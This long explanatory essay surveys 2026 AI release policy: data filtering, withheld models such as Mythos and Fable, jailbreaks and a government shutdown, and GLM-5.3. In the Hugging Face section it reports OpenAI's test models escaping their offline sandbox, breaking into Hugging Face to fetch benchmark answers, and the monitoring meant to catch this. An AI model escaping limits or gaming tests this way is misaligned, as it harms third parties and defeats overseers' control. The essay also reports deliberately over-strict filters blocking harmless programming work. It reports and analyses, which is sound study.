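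Other Chinese companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship. China's government had just proposed restricting exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Such a rule could encourage companies to remove data for show, unless officials ask how much the removal reduced a model's abilities.

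### Facts and skills

Biology and hacking probably gave such different results because the *Deep Ignorance* exam tests knowledge of facts, while Moonshot's test requires a skill. A fact about a virus appears in a limited number of documents, and a model that has read none of them usually cannot work it out. Hacking is largely a matter of understanding what a program does and noticing where it does something its author did not intend. A model learns this from ordinary programming, including fixing bugs.

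OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had already suggested that hacking depends on general ability, since that model failed at it mostly because of general weaknesses. K3.1 Pro had much more general practice than K3, and its hacking improved even without the security exercises.

K3.1 Pro's score has other possible explanations. Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the security material, or the new training may have taught the model to use knowledge that K3 already had. Moonshot would have to train a model of this size from scratch without any security text to find out which explanation is right, and that would be extremely expensive.

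Filtering affects behaviour differently. When researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing examples does not prevent such behaviour because a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. They also suspect that some acquaintance with bad behaviour may help a model recognise and avoid it.

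### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models. Some concern training that resists tampering, tests of altered models, release in stages and ways of tracing models after release. Three are about the choice of training data. (Several of them, including Casper and O'Brien, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so this is not an outside verdict on it.)

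First, filtering works for some dangers but not others, and researchers cannot yet predict which. It has worked for broad areas of science but not for some narrower topics. It can also fail within biology. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, but they cannot say why, because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to find it.

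Filtering is also harder at scale. A filter has to work on images and on text in every language in the training data. Larger models also learn more from each document, so a filter that misses a few documents in a thousand may be good enough for a small model but not for a large one. A developer may only discover this at the end of a training run, when fixing it means training the model again from the start.

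The hardest problem is that a model can learn things that no document states. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example named it. If a model can put together a dangerous method from harmless papers in the same way, a filter that judges each document separately will not prevent it. Removing text can also damage abilities that seemed unrelated to it.

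### The cost to scientists and defenders

The *Deep Ignorance* tests give little idea of how much less useful filtering makes a model to doctors and vaccine designers, because the claim of no noticeable damage covers only subjects outside biology. Experts can make up for part of the loss by giving the model relevant papers. This is easier for them than for a novice with bad intentions, whom the filter is mainly meant to stop, because experts know which papers matter.

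In computer security, defenders and attackers need nearly the same skills. Maier reports Moonshot's argument that open models help teams check old software that hardly anyone reviews. But defenders often have to build a working attack to show that a flaw is serious, and the released model will fail at this more often too. The loss is only 9.5 points, so neither defenders nor attackers have lost much.

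### Modular training

Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also does AI alignment research, have worked on modular training, which could reduce this cost. The developer keeps dangerous text in the training data but reserves some of the model's weights for it. Training on ordinary documents adjusts the ordinary weights, while training on documents labelled as dangerous adjusts only the reserved ones. The developer can then delete the reserved weights and publish the rest, while vetted scientists use the complete model as a closed service. Both versions come from one expensive training run.

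The method is also less affected by labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, an ordinary model learns from it. In a modular model, the reserved weights already handle that topic, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from the missed document, and the developer removes that knowledge by deleting those weights.

Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Fine-tuning took seven times as many steps to restore the biology knowledge as it did after a standard unlearning method.

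The model had only about 250 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about models the size of K3.1 Pro. Deleting weights also doesn't protect against an attacker who supplies the missing facts or steals the complete model from the company's computers. The method works only if developers can separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest, which is plausible for the biology of a few families of viruses. But if hacking skill comes mostly from programming skill, a developer would have to delete much of the programming ability that most people download these models for.

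## Models held back from the public: GPT-2, Claude Mythos and Fable 5

If a developer cannot remove a dangerous skill without ruining the model, the simplest remaining option is to withhold its weights. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, at first letting only about 50 organisations use the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

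### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with a few paragraphs of fairly coherent English. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It released a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

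OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications. In May it settled on a staged release, publishing the model in steps with time between them to look for harm. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the full model of 1.5 billion weights.

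The partners found some cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. In one group, 72% found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A terrorism research centre fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. But nobody found strong evidence of misuse, and OpenAI published the full model on 5 November.

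One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full GPT-2 model was that it seemed only a small step beyond the version already public. The full model scored 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, and the public version scored 6.72. This kind of comparison later troubled people who worked on marginal risk, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

MIT Technology Review reported that AI researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI had taken a smart precaution or staged a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. Other critics compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which they said had done little damage to society because everyone knew that pictures could be faked.

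The critics were mostly right about GPT-2. The delay also achieved little, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that month outsiders published a replication made with about $50,000 of computing time. But the delay did little harm, and a developer who expects to build more dangerous models has some reason to practise delaying the release of a harmless one.

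### Structured access

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, which followed in 2020, but let people use the model through an online service. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned arrangements of this kind into a general approach. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the model and prevent them from escaping the restrictions by altering it or reconstructing its design. Both are easier if the model runs on the developer's computers.

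Shevlane's main idea was to treat AI software as both a tool people can use and information they can share. A bird flu paper is only information, so once a scientist has read it, nobody can control which parts the scientist uses. A developer can set a model to answer a student's question about viruses but not to help someone make one, as long as neither user has the weights.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

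Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software, which fits Moonshot's later experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic believed no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. But it expected others to build similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find the flaws in important software first.

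Anthropic therefore set up a programme for them, which *Project Glasswing* describes. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security. The partners used the model through cloud services, so unlike the first recipients of Llama, they had no copy to leak.

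On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. They included suppliers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

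Within weeks, the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, the model found a way to forge the certificates that identify websites, which would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

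### How few flaws were fixed

Much less of this work has led to fixes. The partners do not have to publish what they find in their own programs, so outsiders can follow only Anthropic's search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its models up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
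| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The reported flaws include some that had not been confirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and its contractors lacked the staff to report them. In May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

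VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its reports, and 217 is the number marked "fixed" there, while 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since repaired, whether or not they replied.

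The larger number better measures how much safer the software has become, and it does not support VulnCheck's claim that fixes have nearly stopped. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's own researcher quoted Anthropic's wider count as 421 in September, up 208 in about two months. That is still slow for a list of more than 5,000.

VulnCheck is more convincing about the quality of the reports. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that severe. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program built into many devices, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The other nine were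 still awaiting a decision. Volunteers spend time on false reports that they could have spent repairing real flaws.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the project.

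The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The secrecy has a reason, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic tries to compensate by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so that people can later check that it has not changed the record. They still cannot check whether a finding is important until the details come out.

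### One model, two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this kind.

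Fable relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. If a request concerns hacking or sensitive biology, they stop Fable from answering and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict, so they are likely to catch a dangerous request even if someone disguises it slightly. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, and often block programmers with innocent questions.

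This partly solves the problem Moonshot had with K3.1 Pro, because a classifier can allow a person's request to fix an ordinary bug and block the same person's request for help attacking a bank. It works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

The speed of the change deserves some suspicion. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release, but it went ahead with a general release a week later. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before, and together with outside testers, including the US and British governments, it had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The safeguards were therefore presumably well advanced by 2 June, but the public could not know what made Anthropic confident in them a week later.

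Anthropic has since kept the two versions separate. In September, it released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Organisations in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Fable has become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

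### What a provider can see

A company that runs its own models can also catch people misusing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and attempts to influence public opinion.

The most worrying cases were in biology. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced work that might have helped someone develop a weapon. Anthropic banned their accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a case from May in which a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project was gain-of-function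 research on chikungunya, a virus with no licensed treatment.

It is hard to tell what such a person intends, because work on a vaccine can look much like work on a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that nobody says outright that they want to kill everybody. Anthropic chose to be overly cautious, so it may well have banned some people whose research was legitimate. The US biosecurity board could not agree about Fouchier's bird flu paper even after hearing from Fouchier, and Anthropic has to make similar judgements about strangers from what they type into a chatbot.

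No developer could have detected these cases on an open-weight model running on the researchers' own computers. But the report describes only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, so readers cannot tell how much went unnoticed. A banned researcher can also switch to an open-weight model, losing only what Claude does better.

The monitoring is also voluntary. Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was counting on AI companies to choose to block weapons of mass destruction, according to Common Dreams. Customers also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps data from Fable for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards.

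### The shutdown of June 2026

Shortly after Fable's release, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its customers'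 nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some reports wrongly gave 18 June as the date of Fable's return.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government had dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless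 programming requests more often.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors would use a jailbreak to get past the safeguards against malicious use. They had some reason to act before they knew how serious the problem was. Until very recently, Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for the public, and it had a commercial interest in concluding that they no longer were. A pause was also reversible. If the jailbreak proved harmless, customers would lose a few weeks of use, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or power company could do far more damage.

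Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. It tested weaker models, and several of them, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and warned that if the government made that the standard, nobody could release a leading model.

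Anthropic was judging its own product here, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on the other models. If the results are right, the shutdown removed very little marginal risk. The directive was also badly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and a ban on foreigners would have cut off hospitals and software companies abroad that wanted to find security flaws in their own systems. Officials probably used export controls because that legal power was readily available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to know the nationality of their AI's users.

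Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure. The directive came in a letter that did not explain the danger in detail.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low, and an agreed score might have shortened the argument.

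### Dependence and concentrated power

Businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening without warning. An open-weight model running on their own machines would have kept working. Bove writes that the government might still turn off Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit. This is especially uncomfortable for customers outside the United States, because the directive targeted them and they have no vote there.

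The same facts support a broader argument against holding models back. When a developer keeps a model from the public, its own staff can still use it, and so can the partners it chooses and perhaps the government. If the model can find flaws in almost any software, these few can spy on or sabotage everybody else. They may also gain a commercial advantage. In April, for example, JPMorganChase got help securing its systems that most other banks did not. If each new model helps its owners build the next one, an early lead could become very hard to challenge.

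A company that controls a model can also change it without its customers knowing. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first deliberately weakened Fable 5's help with AI research and did not tell users. Anthropic reversed this after criticism. People who hold a model's weights can at least be sure that the model has not changed.

A good reply is that concentrated control sometimes protects people from the powerful. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled the models, whereas Meta can do little to enforce Llama's ban on military use.

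The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". There is no public evidence that this quarrel influenced the June directive. But when officials can shut down a product without publishing their reasons, outsiders have trouble telling a safety measure from a punishment. This is a strong argument for the kind of statute Anthropic asked for.

Publishing Mythos Preview in April would not have spread power evenly either. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would have had it on the first day, as would volunteers with no time to fix the flaws it found. Letting many more people use such a model as a service would spread its benefits with less danger, particularly if someone other than the developer set the conditions and heard appeals. Anthropic has widened access from about 50 organisations to 200, and then to the public in a restricted form, but it still decides who gets Mythos.

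### What the delay buys

Holding a model back mainly delays public access until someone publishes an equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 this delay is about four months for general ability and six to seven months for hacking. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

These numbers agree fairly well. Seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement was early November, and GLM-5.3 could already build working attacks by October. (The lag differs from one skill to another, and a single surprising release can shorten it.)

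Six months is plenty of time to deal with a single flaw, since the whole process takes around two months. Maintainers take about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update.

It is far too short for thousands of flaws at once. On 2 November, maintainers had yet to fix about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At the pace of the previous two months, they would need about three and a half years to fix them all. This estimate overstates the problem because some of the reports are mistaken or trivial, but Anthropic also had confirmed flaws it had not yet reported, and its models were still finding more.

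Companies with paid staff can go much faster. In three weeks in May, customers of an Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that can pay people to fix flaws, and money for open-source maintainers might do more good than more reports of flaws.

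Defenders can also use the time for measures that do not depend on finding each flaw. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice intruders. Programmers can use AI models to check new code before release and to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. Much of this advice is old, and organisations that have ignored it for years may not follow it within six months.

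Restricting access also limits who benefits from the delay. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 had Mythos Preview. Each additional user makes misuse a little more likely, but those without access can't use a model of that strength to prepare before the first comparable open-weight model arrives. Fable 5 did not solve this, because its classifiers stop defenders from searching for flaws they need to find. Anthropic's separate scheme for verified security professionals removes some of these blocks and is probably more useful to them.

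A delay of this length helps much less in biology. Six months is long enough to get more DNA suppliers to screen their orders, if someone requires them to, but not to develop a vaccine.

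## The Hugging Face intrusion and GLM-5.3: whether open weights help defenders

The filters on closed models such as Fable 5 block some honest security work along with attacks. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, ran into this problem in July 2026. An AI system had broken into its computers, and the closed models its staff tried would not help them investigate. They finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, which complicates his conclusion.

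### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model attacks flawed software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models were supposed to work offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and, without instruction, broke in to get them. Most already had the right answers, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

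Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, nearly half of them on a single day, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the Italian technology company noze. The agents reached five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

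The log was too long to read by hand in a reasonable time. Hugging Face's staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the analysis meant submitting thousands of real attack commands, and the filters blocked them because they didn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The staff then ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this kind of analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen passwords and keys in the log didn't leave the company's computers during the analysis.

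Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

### Did the defenders need open weights?

When Hugging Face wrote this, it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. The attack involved no open-weight model. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and left out the usual classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. Keeping weights private protects outsiders only as long as the developer controls its own use of the model.

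The missing safeguards would probably have helped. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software it normally uses with ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during this test. It also thinks its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, although it improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so this result slightly overstates how well the monitoring works. People who download a model of similar strength can leave out all these protections, and OpenAI expects open models to reach this level soon.

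Hugging Face needed a model that would do the analysis, and it needed to keep the data in-house. Trusted access can meet the first need. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both reduce refusals for approved defensive work, including malware analysis, according to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*. Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's programme at the time. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* suggests that Hugging Face's French origins probably excluded it from special access. That seems doubtful in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI admitted Hugging Face as soon as it had traced the attack (OpenAI, 2026), though it had an unusual reason to help.

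Another weakness of the programmes is that a company has to apply before it is attacked. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered a verified route for incident responders. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* adds that relaxed access often covers only some of a provider's models. Providers could fix much of this by enrolling likely targets in advance and answering emergency requests at weekends.

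They have some reason to be slow. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that their work was legitimate defense. But strict filters also help attackers. WWT reports that some now put text in their malicious programs to make a defender's AI model refuse to examine them.

Trusted access does not meet the second need, because the logs still go to the provider. A company can cancel stolen passwords before it sends the logs, but they may also contain customers' data. Open weights have a clear advantage here, at least for companies with suitable machines. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). In the compressed format that Hugging Face used, they would take up roughly 400 gigabytes. A small clinic would have to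 rent a computer to run the model, so its data would still leave its premises.

The ability GLM-5.2 used in this case was also fairly mild, since reconstructing an attack from its traces takes much less hacking skill than carrying one out. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models build attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, far below the best closed models. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a good reason to be glad GLM-5.2 was available, but only a weak reason to publish a model that is far better at attacking.

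### Other evidence on defence

The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 separately in June and found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it cost roughly half as much to run as those models. Companies have also begun to build open-weight models specifically for defence, such as Antares, a family of models Cisco released to search code for vulnerabilities.

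One general argument is that restrictions on closed models favour attackers. Telkom University's *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026), a repost of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, grants that the restrictions might in theory even out because they hamper both sides, but this assumes that everyone uses equally restricted models and nobody tries to get round the rules. Attackers do try, and often succeed. The Next Web reported that researchers at FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital's security team is unlikely to use a jailbreak, so the filters mostly restrict the hospital rather than attackers. The developer of a closed model can at least fix it once someone reports a jailbreak.

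Attackers benefit from openness too. In August researchers at Dream, a security company, reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. (An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this is only partial evidence about weights.)

Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI developers, told The Next Web that this was overstated, and the July case supports him. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mainly to work out what the agents had done, and they had been active for more than four days by the time it cut them off. Investigating faster is valuable because it limits the damage from an attack, but it does not stop the next one.

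### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

Most of OpenAI's changes concern its own models. It now monitors written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during tests or reinforcement learning. It is isolating risky experiments more thoroughly and training models to stop and ask for help when a task is impossible. The agents that broke out were mostly stuck on the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

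The company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had breached real systems too.

These changes make another accident less likely, but they do little for a company that a filter locks out during an attack. OpenAI solved that problem for Hugging Face and invited other defenders to apply.

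On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the bill cites the July break-in as an example but requires reports only of incidents outside structured testing. So OpenAI might not have had to report this one. Developers also could not carry out a shutdown order on weights that people had already downloaded.

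### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights three days after first offering the model to subscribers, but it was more careful with its successor, GLM-5.3. When it announced the new model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners would try it in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported.

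Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. It rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's skill at building attacks grew faster than the company had expected, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot did roughly the opposite two months later, when it removed security exercises from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores come from the model card, *GLM-5.3*.

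| Model | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Building attacks (ExploitBench) | ExploitGym tasks solved, longer time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

The model card labels the Mythos 5 row "Fable 5", but DeepLearning.AI and others attribute those results to Mythos 5. Their attribution is more plausible because Fable passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which scored much lower.

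GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is under one percentage point and comes from a single run, so it is best read as a tie. The ExploitGym comparison is also rough because, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed and apparently took the American models' results from elsewhere. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of more than 20 points on ExploitBench.

So the model matched the best closed models at finding flaws, which both defenders and attackers need to do, but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. That made it fairly well suited to defense, but not harmless. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and comfortably above Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI's Firefox tests later showed that it could build attacks on real software.

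On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product and had just let its own models break into another company, but Brockman had also seen firsthand what such models can do without safeguards.

### The 2,436 flaws

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 mainly as a benefit to defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had already found, with security teams in China, in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel. baeke.info (2026) reports that human experts had reviewed the findings, that the oldest flaw dated from 1981, and that the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years. Reports differ on their severity. Axios described more than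 1,000 as critical or high, while baeke.info counted 1,097 as medium to high.

At the time of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, so outsiders could examine about 2% of them. Secrecy is normal while maintainers write a fix, but it makes Z.ai's total as hard to check as Anthropic's. The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how much safer software has become, as Project Glasswing had already shown.

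Z.ai and its partners found these flaws before the weights were public. A closed developer can run the same kind of programme, and Anthropic had already done so. Open weights also let a company search its own private code without applying for access or showing the code to a provider. This matters most to the many organisations that were not among Anthropic's roughly 200 partners. Nobody has counted how many flaws those organisations have found and fixed with GLM-5.3, although that number would be the best evidence for Z.ai's case.

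### What two weeks could do

The delay was useful mainly because Z.ai could still decide not to release the weights. If a partner had found that the model could take over a power company's network unaided, for example, Z.ai could have withheld them. The delay also let the partners search their own systems before the release.

The delay was too short for the rest of the world to prepare, because it takes around two months to fix even one serious flaw and get the fix to users. According to noze, the weights came out on 25 August, three days early, so the delay lasted 11 days. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview for two months before the public got even a restricted version of a comparable model.

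Delaying a release also gives the developer no control over the model once it is out, as Z.ai acknowledged. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times, and volunteers had posted compressed copies that run on cheaper machines. If Z.ai used the delay to strengthen the model's refusals, people could still remove them. The model card describes at length how Z.ai measured the model's abilities but includes no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what the company learned during the delay.

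### A condition for the largest hosts

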